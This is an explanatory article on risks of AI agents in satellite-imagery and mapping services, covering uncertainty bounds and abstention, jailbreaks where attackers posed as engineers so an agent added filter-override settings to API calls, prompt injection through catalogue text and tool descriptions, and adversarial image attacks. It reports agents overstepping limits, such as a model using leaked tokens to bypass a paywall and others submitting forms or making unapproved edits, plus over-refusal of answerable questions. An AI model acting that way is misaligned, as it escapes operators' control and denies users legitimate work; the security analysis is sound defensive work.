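The brackets mean rounding down. Since k must be at least 1, a 95% guarantee needs 19 past floods and a 99% guarantee needs 99.

The service can build an inner mask in the same way. For each past flood, it finds the lowest cut-off at which every marked pixel was truly flooded, then keeps the highest of the nine cut-offs. The pixels above it are almost certainly under water, again with a 90% guarantee.

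Suppose the inner mask for the new flood covers 6 km² and the outer mask covers 14 km². The agent can then report a flooded area of 6 to 14 km². Each mask fails at most 10% of the time, so both hold at least 80% of the time. If a population grid places 1,900 people within the inner mask and 5,200 within the outer one, these are the bounds on the number of people exposed.

The bounds on the mask carry over directly to area and head count because adding pixels can never reduce either. To find the largest possible area of newly flooded land, the agent has to subtract the *inner* mask of the earlier water from the *outer* mask of the later water. The two masks don't bound an average, such as the mean income of flooded households, because it can rise or fall as the mask grows. Pixels under cloud have no usable score and must count as possibly flooded, or the upper bound is false. The guarantee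 doesn't cover errors in the population grid.

The guarantee also holds only on average across floods. Suppose four in five floods are rural, and the mask contains the whole flood in 98% of rural cases but only 58% of urban ones. The average is still 90%, but a city's rescue service would be relying on a mask that misses part of the flood about four times in ten. Calibrating separately for urban floods would help if the service had data on enough of them.

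A more serious weakness is the assumption that the new flood resembles the old ones. A different region, season or sensor can make this false, and the stated 90% then has no basis. Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents would notice one such change. In most of their 22 tests, they scaled one satellite's values by up to 20% from 2018 onwards, while data from other satellites remained accurate. Agents then gave wrong answers to 53.5% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. Only 21% of those wrong runs reported a break in the data, and 3.5% attributed it to the instrument. One run noted that a second satellite showed no significant decline on its own, but still answered that the vegetation had declined. An agent that misses a change like this would also keep quoting conformal bounds that were no longer valid.

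### Does abstention make agents less useful?

Users want answers, and an agent that keeps declining will lose them. Angelidis and colleagues reply that each service can choose its own balance of risk and coverage, and that a declined request costs minutes while a confident wrong map can cost lives. A simple rule makes the first point concrete. If a right answer brings a benefit B, a wrong one does harm C, and declining costs nothing, the agent should answer only when its probability of being right exceeds:

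C / (B + C)

For a journalist's background map, a wrong answer might do as much harm as a right answer does good (C = B), and the agent should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. For an evacuation map, the harm might be nine times the good (C = 9B), and the agent should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. The threshold falls when declining to answer also does harm. That harm can be serious in the first hours of a disaster, because a rescue team has to choose where to go even without a map.

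Their reply also assumes that agents decline the right requests. GPT-6 Astra declined 25 of the answerable questions about what was on the ground in all three attempts, and Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those correctly every time. When Astra declined such questions, it had typically made only two tool calls, and in 95% of cases had not looked at an image. Such refusals miss answers that a little more work would have found. Before accepting a refusal, a service could require the agent to show which searches it ran and which images it examined.

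When the data cannot answer a question, an agent can answer a related one instead of refusing. Google's agent has instructions to use another dataset as a proxy when the ideal measurement is unavailable. Estimating a camp's population from the number of tents, for example, may be better than nothing, provided the agent tells the user that it counted tents.

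## Attacks through conversations, catalogues and images

The failures described so far can happen by accident, but an attacker can also cause them by controlling part of what the agent reads or sees.

| Way in | What the attacker must control | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| The user's messages | An account or a public chat window | Harmful requests to an image catalogue, leaked credentials, help with stalking |
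| Text that the agent retrieves | A catalogue entry, a name or note on a shared map, or a tool's description | The agent picks the wrong scene or misuses a tool, and the user sees an ordinary reply |
| The image | The file on its way to the agent, or the ground in the picture | A wrong description, a false cloud, a hidden or mislabelled change |

Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input so that the agent treats it as an instruction. In direct injection, the attacker is the user. In indirect injection, according to *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), the instruction is in outside content that the agent consults while working for someone else, and whoever wrote it has no authority over the agent. A language model receives the user's request and the retrieved text in the same context, so it has to determine which to follow.

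*SentryBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents in public-safety services, separates attacks that suppress a real emergency from attacks that trigger an unwarranted response. An attack on a flood-mapping agent, for example, might leave a flooded district off the map or send boats to a dry one.

### Attacks on a commercial imagery assistant

Researchers at the University of Waterloo attacked an assistant built for SkyWatch, a Canadian company with an online catalogue of satellite imagery. *Risk-Aware LLM Agents for Geospatial Data Retrieval* (Gao, Cumming and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent talks to the user and another turns the request into a structured call to the catalogue's programming interface (API). The attacker was another language model, which had five turns per conversation and adapted its messages to the replies. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1,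 and a score of 0.8 counted as a successful attack.

| Attacker's goal | Mean score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulating the API call | 0.09 | 1.0 |
| Provoking an inappropriate tone or topic | 0.22 | 0.8 |
| Drawing the agent off topic | 0.19 | 1.0 |

The median was 0 for all three goals. The low mean for API manipulation therefore reflects many complete failures and a few complete successes. In the successful cases, the attacker posed as someone with authority, such as an engineer at the company. The agent then added settings to its API call that would override filters, suppress warnings and allow thousands of retries. The earliest full success came on the fourth turn, so a single-message test would have missed it.

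The researchers gave the attacker the format of the agent's API calls, an advantage an outsider would lack. But most tests used a cheap model as the attacker, and a stronger one manipulated the API more successfully. The scores describe only the call the agent wrote. A server that rejects unknown settings would have ignored the additions, while one that accepts them could have returned data the customer had no right to see.

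Gao and colleagues compared three levels of protection. The first version had no safety rules, the second had them in the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), and the third added a guard agent that read every message between the user and the other agents and could block it. The rules in the prompt lowered the attack scores, and the guard blocked every attack. The figures in the table come from tests with the rules in the prompt.

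The researchers nevertheless found the guard "overly rigid" for normal conversation and left it out of their remaining tests. They do not report how many legitimate requests it refused, so its perfect record is hard to interpret. A guard that blocked every message would have the same record. Imagery requests are also often ambiguous. For example, an aid agency and a smuggler might use the same words to ask for the latest picture of a border crossing.

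### Why better prompts were not enough

In a follow-up study, *Securing Multi-Agent GIS Systems*, Gao, Kotta and colleagues (2026) tested whether better instructions could replace such a guard. They rebuilt the company's assistant and attacked it with eight personas, each with its own aim. Every persona held 100 conversations of up to three turns with the assistant using its original system prompt, and 100 with it using an improved prompt, to which a program had added worked examples of attacks and good replies.

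| Attacker's aim | Success with original prompt | Success with improved prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Extract credentials | 0% | 0% |
| Extract the system prompt and internal addresses | 0% | 0% |
| Get help with unrelated tasks | 77% | 66% |
| Get around the rules on competitors | 39% | 39% |
| Get an offer of impossible imagery | 29% | 31% |
| Get recommendations without a usable location | 21% | 22% |
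| Make the agent chatty and informal | 12% | 10% |
| Break the required output format | 1% | 0% |

The zeros are reassuring but do not prove that the credentials are safe. With no successes in 100 conversations, the true rate could still be about 3%, and a real attacker could continue past three turns. The only sizeable improvement, from 77% to 66%, could be due to chance at this sample size.

The persona that asked for impossible imagery demanded, for example, pictures with a resolution of 2 centimetres, and insisted when the agent refused. The agent gave in during about three in ten conversations. An honest customer who doesn't accept a refusal might get the same result, and then wait for a product that does not exist.

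Gao and colleagues think the improved prompt failed here because the agent that recommends products writes its structured answer directly, without a reasoning step in which the examples could influence it. They conclude that the system should enforce these rules at the routing layer, the software that decides which agent receives a message, before the recommending agent runs.

A program at that point could compare the requested resolution with the finest one in the catalogue and block requests for 2-centimetre pixels. It could also check that a request includes coordinates before passing it on. Unlike a language model, which can give in to a persistent user, the program would apply the same numerical comparison every time. The researchers did not build such a check or test whether adding a reasoning step would help, so their explanation remains a plausible guess. Permission scopes and order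 confirmation apply the same principle to purchases.

Some rules can't be reduced to a comparison, because deciding whether a question is off topic or a request is sinister requires a judgement about meaning. For these rules, Gao and colleagues suggest using a separate language model to examine each API call before it runs. That model could make mistakes too, but it would check the finished call, and a developer could keep the attacker's persuasive messages out of its context.

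### Requests to watch a person

Someone can use a correctly working agent to stalk a former partner, because its normal job is to find places and fetch pictures of them.

In the API study, Gao and colleagues found that successful attackers often set up a role-play that involved retrieving geospatial data. They then asked the agent to describe how someone might use the data for surveillance, stalking, crime or military purposes, typically under the pretext of writing a story. According to the follow-up study, attacks framed as geospatial work succeed more often because the agents are designed to keep such conversations going. Neither study gives a separate success rate for stalking requests, and an agent can write a story about surveillance without tracking anyone.

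Satellite images alone are poorly suited to following a person, because at a resolution of 30 centimetres someone seen from above fills only a few pixels, too few to recognise. They can show a car in a driveway, however, and a series of images could reveal when a house is usually empty. The risk grows if the agent can also search other records. *SentryBench* includes attacks that induce an agent to query citizens' records too broadly.

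A guard that checks one message at a time would have difficulty detecting a user who asks for an address, then a recent image, then images from ten more dates, because each request looks ordinary on its own. The service would be more likely to notice if it also checked its order history for repeated images of one private home.

### Instructions hidden in retrieved text

Many catalogues describe their images in a standard format called STAC. *Towards Intelligent Geospatial Data Discovery* (2026), which presents a data-search system built from several agents, lists the text fields that a STAC collection can contain, including a title, a description, keywords and the provider's name. An agent reads these fields to decide which dataset suits the request.

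Map files also contain free text. *GISclaw* requires its agent to begin every task by printing the column names and a few sample rows. This is good practice, since the agent would otherwise have to guess that a column called "ACSHHBPOV" contains a poverty rate. But the model then also reads whatever someone has typed into those rows, such as the name of a shop on a public map.

An attacker who can edit the map or publish a dataset needs no access to the agent or its user. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) considers an attacker who controls only the text label attached to each sensor reading, not the numbers. The attacker could gain this control by breaking into a data supplier's system or registering their own data source. In a satellite catalogue, checking the entry's CRS, pixel size and dates would not reveal the attack.

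No published study appears to have measured how often a geospatial agent obeys instructions hidden in a catalogue entry or a map attribute. The Waterloo researchers list injection through geospatial metadata as future work. The closest evidence comes from agents that do other jobs.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Participants hid instructions in emails, web pages, code and tool results. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user concealed it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average success rate against agents that call tools, as remote-sensing agents do, was 4.8%.

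The rates for a satellite catalogue could be higher or lower than these. The participants saw the whole conversation before they wrote their text and knew exactly which action to aim for, while someone who plants text in a catalogue would have to guess both. For that reason, Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn.

But the rates average over many poor attempts, and an attacker can practise in private and use only what works. When the researchers repeated successful attacks on the same models, the attacks worked again at least half of the time on the Claude and GPT models. One attack template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios with small changes. At least one attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main competition.

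The models date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to attack. Of 2,679 attacks that had each succeeded against at least one model, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

Attackers can also hide instructions in tool descriptions. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that servers use to describe their tools to agents. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) added a malicious tool to the tool lists of 45 real servers. The tool's description instructed the agent to misuse one of the legitimate tools, so the malicious tool never had to run. Across 20 model settings, the attack succeeded in 36.5% of cases on average and in 72.8% with o1-mini, the most vulnerable model. No model refused more than 3% of the attacks.

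The most effective method had an average success rate of 46.7% and changed only an argument, not the agent's choice of tool. In a mapping agent, a similar attack could replace the area of interest in an order, and the list of tool calls would still look normal. All of these models are now old, so the rates are best treated as historical. The underlying problem is that an agent still has to read the description of every tool it might use, including tools from strangers.

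One defence is to limit the text that reaches the model. *PIPES* (2026), which proposes a defence based on provenance, distinguishes narrow fields in a tool's response, such as a price, from open-ended content, such as a web page. A catalogue agent could receive only each scene's coordinates, date, sensor and resolution, all in fixed formats. This would remove most of the places where an attacker could hide malicious text, but also the titles and descriptions that help the agent find suitable data.

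A compromise would be to let a model without tools read the descriptions and return only the identifiers of matching scenes. A malicious description could still make the model choose the wrong scene, but it could not pass a command to the agent that places orders. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs of this general kind, which keep untrusted text away from decisions about what to do next.

### Altered image files

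An attacker can also change an image so that people see nothing unusual but a model misreads it. Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *GeoThreat*, make a vision-language model describe a different scene from the one in the picture. They search for a small change δ to the original image x that solves:

minimise L(f(x + δ), f(xₜ)), with no pixel value changed by more than 16/255

Here xₜ is a picture of the scene that the attacker wants the model to report. The encoder f turns an image into a list of numbers that represents its content, and L measures how far apart two lists are. The limit of 16/255 is about 6% of the brightness range. After 300 small adjustments to a picture of a housing estate, the encoder may turn it into a list similar to the one for a car park.

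The attacker does not need access to the model under attack. Fu and colleagues used five public encoders to calculate their changes to the images, then tested the altered images on other models. They counted an attack as successful if a judge model rated the description of the altered image as more similar than not to the description of the target scene.

| Model | Success rate in two tests |
|---|---|
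| GPT-5-mini | 50% and 71% |
| GeoChat (remote sensing) | 72% and 75% |
| TeoChat (remote sensing) | 71% and 73% |
| InstructBLIP (general, open) | 88% and 88% |

With unaltered images, the rate was 0% for every model. Specialised training on satellite images evidently gave no protection.

*From Clouds to Hallucinations* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CloudWeb, an attack on systems that look up reference texts for an image before describing it. CloudWeb lays cloud and haze patterns over the image so that the system retrieves texts about weather. The attacker needs a copy of the retrieval model to design the patterns, but the attack itself changes only the image.

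On 700 images, the share with a weather text among the top five results rose from 0.7% to 43.3% with the most vulnerable retrieval model, and to 8.6% with the least vulnerable. Random cloud patterns reached only 5.6% on the most vulnerable model, so the effect comes mainly from the pattern's design rather than from cloudiness itself. The researchers then passed the 303 successful cases to six models that write answers. Qwen2.5-VL, the most affected, gave a new weather-related answer in 172 of them, about a quarter of the 700 images. An agent that relied on such an answer might discard a usable image of a flood.

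Change detection depends on two images, so an attacker can choose which one to alter. Yu, Xu and Ghamisi (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*, tested six models that mark where land cover has changed and what it changed from and to. They changed each pixel value by at most 2/255. An attack with full access to the model reduced the main accuracy score by 85 to 90%, while random noise within the same limit had almost no effect.

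The attacks did less damage to the models' maps of where something had changed, cutting their score by 23 to 32%. A user might therefore see changes in roughly the right places but with the wrong labels, such as forest cleared for farmland marked as another kind of change. Altering only one of the two images still cut the main score by 53 to 73% and made the labels for the unaltered image less accurate too, so an attacker who tampers with a new image can spoil its comparison with an old one stored safely in an archive.

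When Yu and colleagues designed the changes on one model and tried them on another, the average loss was only 4.4%. GeoThreat, which also has no access to its target, works much better, but it allows changes eight times as large and uses five encoders at once. Many vision-language models also contain an encoder from the same family as those five. Yu and colleagues warn that a stronger transfer method might also succeed against change detectors.

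None of the three studies tested a purpose-built defence. CloudWeb kept most of its effect after compression, resizing and mild blurring, so routine processing of the file is not enough to stop it. Fu and colleagues cite earlier defences for remote-sensing models, such as training on attacked images and using a generative model to clean the input, but did not test them against their own attack.

The studies also did not test attacks on a full agent. They tested a vision-language model, a retrieval system with a text generator, and a change detector, none of which could choose another tool or fetch a second image. No published test appears to follow an altered satellite image through an agent's complete trajectory. An agent might detect the alteration if it compared the image with radar data. But the agents in *RSure-Agent* usually repeated a tool's accidental errors in their final answers,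 and they would have no more reason to reject an error caused by an attack.

### What would survive a real satellite image

All three attacks change the file after the satellite has taken the picture. The attacker needs a way to get the altered file to the agent, for example by breaking into an archive, running an unofficial copy of one, or uploading the image as a user. Nobody could reproduce GeoThreat's changes on the ground. At 30 centimetres per pixel, each of its 224-by-224-pixel test images would cover a square 67 metres wide, and the attacker would have to adjust the brightness of every 30-centimetre patch in it.

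Even patterns that look natural may exist only in the image file. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) blends fog patterns into the file, as CloudWeb does with its clouds. The paper calls these patterns physically plausible, but an attacker can't arrange real fog in a chosen shape.

In a physical attack, the attacker puts printed or painted patterns on or near an object so that a detector misses it. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) reviews mixed results. One team put patches on and around cars and reported that the attack worked in the real world. Another found such attacks much harder to carry out than earlier work had suggested and concluded that the threat may be lower.

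These results are hard to apply to satellites, which take images from much farther away. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) photographed its printed patches from about 40 and 60 metres. In a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels, a patch of 1.5 by 2 metres on a car roof would cover about 5 by 7 pixels, and any fine pattern would blur. *ColorFD* (2026) instead uses several small squares of plain colour, which are easier to make and place. Coarse designs like this should lose less detail, but they must also be several pixels wide to show up.

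Text written on the ground or on a roof might also work as an attack when it appears in satellite images. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which printed text still influenced a model when it appeared in ordinary photographs. If a model needs letters about seven pixels tall, they would have to be 2 metres tall for the best commercial satellites, which would fit on a warehouse roof, and 70 metres tall for Sentinel-2.

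### Forged images

A forged satellite image shows something that was not there or hides something that was, and it can fool people as well as models. The forger might paste a burnt village into a genuine scene or generate the whole image with an image model. The forger needs the same access as someone who alters a file, or a catalogue that accepts uploads from strangers, to get the image to an agent.

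The best protection against both kinds of tampering is to check where the file came from. An agent's download tool could accept scenes only from the satellite operator's own archive and compare each file's digital fingerprint with the one the operator publishes. This would detect even a change of one brightness step in one pixel. The check would not help if the attacker had broken into the archive or if the user supplied the picture. In those cases, an analyst could look for the burnt village in another satellite's image from the same week.

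## Orders, edits and other actions on live systems

If an agent can place orders, edit a shared map or send a warning, its mistakes take effect as soon as the tool call goes through. The damage depends on who notices, how soon, and whether anyone can undo the action. The times below are rough estimates because nobody seems to have measured them for agents.

| Action | Who would notice a mistake | How soon | Can anyone undo it? |
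|---|---|---|---|
| Buying an existing image | The customer | On opening the file or reading the bill | Not at SkyFi, where charges are final |
| Tasking a satellite | The customer | When the image arrives, perhaps days later | No, and the event may be over by then |
| Overwriting or deleting a map layer | Colleagues who use the layer | At once if the layer is gone, perhaps months later if some values are wrong | Yes, if a backup or an earlier version exists |
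| Editing a public map | Other mappers, or a driver on a wrong route | Hours to years | Usually, but it gets harder as others edit the same features |
| Publishing an alert | The emergency service and the people who receive the alert | Minutes for some false alarms, much longer for a district left off the warning | Only in part, because people may already have acted |

Alerts are hard to take back even when the sender notices quickly. In January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency sent a false missile warning to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones, and by then many people had taken shelter.

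### Ordering an image from SkyFi

SkyFi, the imagery seller mentioned earlier, publishes the documentation for the service that agents connect to, so it is possible to follow an order step by step. The customer signs in, and the customer's AI application receives a token, a digital pass that it presents with its requests. SkyFi divides the permissions into three:

- Read permission covers searching for images, turning place names into polygons and looking up past orders.
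- Write permission covers saved AOIs and other settings in the account.
- Order permission covers buying images and running paid analyses.

An agent that only compares images needs the first of these. Write permission does not let an agent spend money, but it can affect later spending. If an agent moves the boundary of a saved AOI by mistake, the next order for that AOI will buy an image of the wrong place.

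One of SkyFi's examples is a new 25 km² image of Berlin. The recommended sequence for such an order is as follows.

1. The agent looks up the account and its remaining budget.
2. It converts "Berlin" into a polygon in WKT, a text format for shapes, with coordinates in degrees (EPSG:4326).
3. It fetches a cloud forecast and suggests clearer dates if there are any.
4. It sends the planned order to a validation tool. This dry run is free and returns the exact price, the satellite provider and the area, or the reason the order would fail.
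5. It shows the customer the total and asks for explicit agreement to pay it.
6. It calls the ordering tool with the argument confirm=True. The server validates the order again and refuses to charge if the order fails.

Paid analyses, such as detecting ships or standing water, work similarly. If the agent sets `confirm` to `False`, the tool returns only a price.

### What the server enforces

The server controls the sign-in, the permissions and the second validation, so an agent can't bypass them by choosing a different action. Neither can an attacker who manipulates the agent's API calls, as in the Waterloo tests.

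The customer's agreement in step 5 has no such protection. SkyFi's documentation tells the agent to ask the customer, but the agent sets confirm=True itself. The server receives the same call whether the customer agreed to the price, said "looks good" about something else, or never saw a price.

The rest of the documentation supports this reading, except for an interactive order form that appears in the chat and places the order when the user clicks "Execute". Apart from this form, the documentation describes no message from the customer to the server and no approval code tied to the quoted price. Some AI applications also ask the user before they run a tool, though users can often switch these prompts off. SkyFi may also have checks that it does not document. SkyFi promises on its product page to confirm the exact price before charging anything, but in the documented sequence this happens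 only if the agent follows its instructions.

SkyFi could close the gap by sending the customer a link with the price and a map, and charging only after the customer opens the link and approves the order. Banks already do something similar for many card payments. The server could also issue a quote number during the dry run and accept an order only if its AOI and price match the quote, which would stop an agent from changing the AOI after the customer had agreed.

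Repeat orders make it less clear what the customer has approved. SkyFi's launch announcement lists recurring orders and automated re-orders as features, and the product page describes the monitoring tools as designed for autonomous agents. The documentation gives no rule on whether the customer must confirm each repeat. If one approval covers them all, a wrong area of interest could cost the customer money with each repeat.

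### Berlin in the Arabian Sea

Berlin lies at 52.52 degrees north and 13.40 degrees east. People usually give the latitude first, and so does the official definition of EPSG:4326. By common convention, however, WKT puts longitude first:

POINT(13.40 52.52)

An agent that writes Berlin's coordinates in the usual spoken order, latitude first, produces POINT(52.52 13.40). Software reads this as 52.52 degrees east and 13.40 degrees north, which is in open sea more than 200 km south of the Yemeni mainland. It can't reject the point as impossible, because both numbers are within the permitted range. The same mistake with Tokyo would fail at once, because it would give a latitude of 139.7 degrees and the maximum is 90.

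SkyFi's place-name tool makes the mistake less likely, because the agent doesn't have to write the coordinates itself. But a customer may supply coordinates, or the agent may skip the tool. SkyFi also has a tool that draws an AOI of a given size around a centre point. If the agent gives it the swapped coordinates and asks for 25 km², the tool will return a polygon of the right size, but in the sea.

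None of the documented checks would reject this order. Customers buy images of the sea to look for ships and oil spills, so the location is normal. The forecast tool would return the real forecast for that stretch of water, and the dry run would return the correct price for 25 km². The agent would then ask for permission as instructed, in a message describing a new 25 km² image of Berlin at the expected price, and the customer would agree.

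A different version of the mistake would leave a clue. Suppose the agent draws a correct 25 km² square around Berlin and then swaps every pair of coordinates. The square's size in degrees stays the same, but a degree of longitude is longer near the equator, so the area grows:

25 km² × cos(13.4°) / cos(52.5°) ≈ 40 km²

The dry run would return 40 km², and an attentive customer might ask why.

Buying an existing image is also safer in this respect. SkyFi sells only the part of an image that overlaps the AOI, and an image of Berlin does not overlap a polygon in the Arabian Sea. With a new capture, there is no image to compare the AOI with until the satellite takes one.

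For a new capture, the documented process relies on a person looking at the map. SkyFi can show an interactive map in the chat, but only in AI applications that support it. In others, the customer may see only text.

Before the confirmation, a program could convert the centre of the AOI back into a place name and show "Arabian Sea" next to the price. It could also block the order if the AOI does not overlap the polygon for the place the customer named. Geocoding tools make mistakes too, as the test in Bayamón showed, but even a rough one should reveal an error of about 5,500 km.

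### Editing OpenStreetMap

OpenStreetMap is a free map of the world that volunteers maintain and many navigation apps and aid organisations use. Anyone with an account can edit it, and changes go live without approval. The OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Automated Edits code of conduct* applies whenever the person in control doesn't review each changed object. It covers bots, scripts, data imports and large find-and-replace operations. The code doesn't mention language models, but an agent that edits the map by itself falls under it.

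Before an agent starts making automated edits to OpenStreetMap, its operator must publish a plan that gives a contact, the reason for the edits and the exact method for choosing and changing objects. Mappers in the affected area then discuss the plan. Clifford Snow, of the OpenStreetMap Foundation's Data Working Group, told one editor that the discussion typically takes two weeks and that automated edits need their own account. The first run should be small, and the operator must keep the data needed to reverse it. Each changeset, a batch of edits saved together, must carry a tag that marks it as automated and a link to the plan.

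The requirement for an exact method is hard for an agent to meet, because a language model decides case by case, while a script follows rules that mappers can read in advance. The code also rules out blanket approval for vague aims such as fixing misspelled tags.

Its examples show why even spelling can be difficult to correct. The tag "playground=swingy" looks like a misspelling of "swing", but the mapper may have meant "springy". The tag "building=houseq" probably comes from someone who pressed Q to square a building's corners but typed the letter into the tag instead. An agent that only removed the "q" would leave the outline crooked, with no sign that it still needed fixing.

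At least one mapper has tried giving an agent direct access. In comments on a diary post, *Experimenting with Open Interpreter to make edits for me*, the mapper describes two changesets made with a chatbot that writes and runs its own code. The mapper eventually wanted to describe bulk changes in plain English, see a list of the proposed edits and then approve them. Approving the list could amount to individual review if it has 50 entries and the mapper looks at each one, but that is much less plausible with 5,000 entries.

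Volunteers enforce the rules by blocking accounts and reversing edits. In 2026, Fitzpatrick blocked an account that had published a plan and a forum post but had apparently filled its messages with "walls of AI text", which did not count as communicating with other mappers (*OSM_PGM_TR blocked by Fizzie-DWG*). An agent that wrote both the edits and the replies to objections would presumably be blocked too.

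Most documented bad edits come from people. In an older case, OpenStreetMap moderators blocked a mapper who had misunderstood a tag and, in a series of large-scale edits, replaced it with one that was invalid for the feature. An agent with the same misunderstanding could make the same error across a country before anyone objected.

Someone then has to find the bad edits. HeiGIT, a geoinformation institute in Heidelberg, reports on a study that trained models to recognise roads mapped with AI assistance. The models were most accurate on data that was purely human or purely AI-generated, and less accurate on the mixed edits found in the real map. If an operator doesn't tag automated edits, a detector can't be relied on to find them later.

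Reversing an edit can also cause damage. Suppose an agent gives 500 roads the wrong surface on Monday, and by Friday other mappers have corrected the course of 40 of them. Restoring Sunday's version of every road would erase those corrections, so someone has to fix the surface of those 40 by hand. The code warns that a rollback can be "hard or impossible" once others have edited the same features, and that it may harm good edits mixed in with the bad ones.

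Liotier's *My changesets reverted without even an attempt to contact me* (2026) describes such damage near Kampala. An experienced mapper reversed three of Liotier's large changesets, and Liotier later found malformed shapes on the map. This account gives one side of a dispute, and no agent was involved, but an automatic "undo" could easily cause the same damage.

The code suggests an alternative that suits agents better, which is to send suspected errors to a quality-control service such as Osmose, where a person with time and local knowledge decides what to change. The number of reviewers limits this approach. According to HeiGIT's *AI-assisted mapping*, the people who check AI-generated map data increasingly face more of it than they can handle.

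### Write access in Esri's software

Many governments and companies keep their maps in ArcGIS, a family of products from the software company Esri. A city might use it to record property boundaries or water pipes, so a wrong edit is more serious than a wrong answer in a chat.

Esri has so far given outside agents mostly tools that leave the data unchanged. Esri's *MCP for ArcGIS Location Services*, a test version, lets an agent look up addresses and elevations, calculate routes and produce map images. Esri says the server offers an agent only the tools its token permits. Esri's *Integration and interoperability* describes a broader connection that adds data queries and geoprocessing. Its examples do not include editing, but Esri does not rule it out and plans to add more operations.

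Esri's own assistant for its desktop program can do more. Bajaj's *Try the ArcGIS Pro assistant 3.7 beta and get more done* lists actions that include managing land-parcel records and realigning routes through guided editing. All the actions are on by default, but users can switch off individual actions or whole groups. Esri presents this setting mainly as a way to get faster and more accurate responses, so users may not think of it as a safety control. The assistant can't yet carry out a complex workflow from a single request, which limits how much it can do before the user sees a result.

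Esri's agent server offers no tool for editing maps, but an agent may be able to edit them through Power Automate, Microsoft's tool for automating office tasks. AkshayHarshe (2026) announced on Esri's forum that ArcGIS's connector for Power Automate can now add, update and delete map features. An agent that can start a workflow that uses the connector can therefore change the map.

Independent developers have built connections with fewer restrictions. PolicyLayer's *ArcGIS MCP* counts 157 tools in one of them, 65 of which can change or destroy data. PolicyLayer, which sells software for controlling agents, warns that these tools have no built-in limits. But Glama's *ArcGIS MCP*, a directory entry for what appears to be the same project, shows that write operations are off until someone enables them. A single setting enables creating, editing and deleting, so a user who turns it on to let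 the agent correct a street's name may also be allowing it to delete the street's record.

What an agent can do depends on the account it signs in with as well as its tools. If it signs in as an administrator, a colleague with view-only access to the map could use it to delete a layer. GEO Jobe, which sells ArcGIS tools, compares such an agent to a passkey and argues that agents should have only the permissions of the person using them. Esri's guidance also allows an agent to have its own identity with limited permissions, or to use a defined subset of a user's permissions.

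### Incidents on live websites

No public report appears to describe a remote-sensing agent that bought the wrong image, damaged a live map or issued a false alert. General-purpose agents have taken comparable actions on other live systems, including a map.

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed a series of unintended actions by its Claude models, most of them during internal tests. In one of these tests, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Claude Mythos 5 used a local government's property map whose website sent a settings file containing working access tokens to every visitor's browser. The model took the tokens and queried the map's server directly, which gave it data that the public normally had to pay for. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* adds that the model's task was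 to identify the place in a photograph and that it could not click links on the page as a person would.

In another case, testers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to fill in a form but stop before the final submission. It submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. An agent ordering through SkyFi could similarly set confirm=True because it expects the server to still ask the customer for confirmation.

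The same model also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its instructions were to carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. They barred it from logging in or sharing personal information, but not from submitting forms. The tip is roughly comparable to a false alert, since both send an invented report to an emergency service. The police system marked it as spam, so no investigator spent time on it. Anthropic found the submission 72 days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

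Anthropic judged the real-world impact of these cases to be minimal. The report gives no rate for such actions. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that US officials said on the day of the disclosure that AI companies must now notify the organisations affected by such incidents.

Wikipedia is the closest parallel to OpenStreetMap, since volunteers maintain both and both require approval for bots. The Wikimedia Foundation found that OpenAI agents had edited its sites without approval, according to Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026). Almost all the edits were in test areas, and none appeared on pages that ordinary readers see. The agents also made millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage of a query service in May. Agents can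 harm a shared service just by reading from it, so a public map server needs limits on requests as well as edits.

### Which safeguard stops which failure

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires, which prevents actions outside that task. A search agent with only SkyFi's read permission cannot buy an image, even if a hidden instruction or its own faulty plan leads it to try. This protection does not extend to tasks that require permission to buy, such as the Berlin order. It also depends on the service's owner, because an operator's limits on its own agent do little if every visitor to a website can get a working token.

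A spending cap limits the damage from repeated or oversized orders. Suppose an image costs $200 and the connection fails just after the charge. An agent that assumes the order failed and places it ten times will spend $2,000, while a daily cap of $500 would stop it after the second order. The server has to enforce the cap, since an agent that is already making a mistake may ignore its budget. SkyFi tells the agent how much budget remains, but its documentation doesn't specify whether the server refuses an order that exceeds it. A unique number for each order would prevent duplicates more directly, because the server could ignore repeats with the same number. Neither measure would stop an agent from ordering a single $200 image of the wrong place, such as the Arabian Sea.

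Staging copies protect map layers from bad edits. The agent works on a copy, a program lists the differences, and a person decides whether to publish them. If someone asks an agent to remove 12 demolished houses and its filter matches 1,200, the list makes the mistake obvious. The agent must not have access to the live layer while it works or while the changes await review. In one of Anthropic's cases, a model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it.

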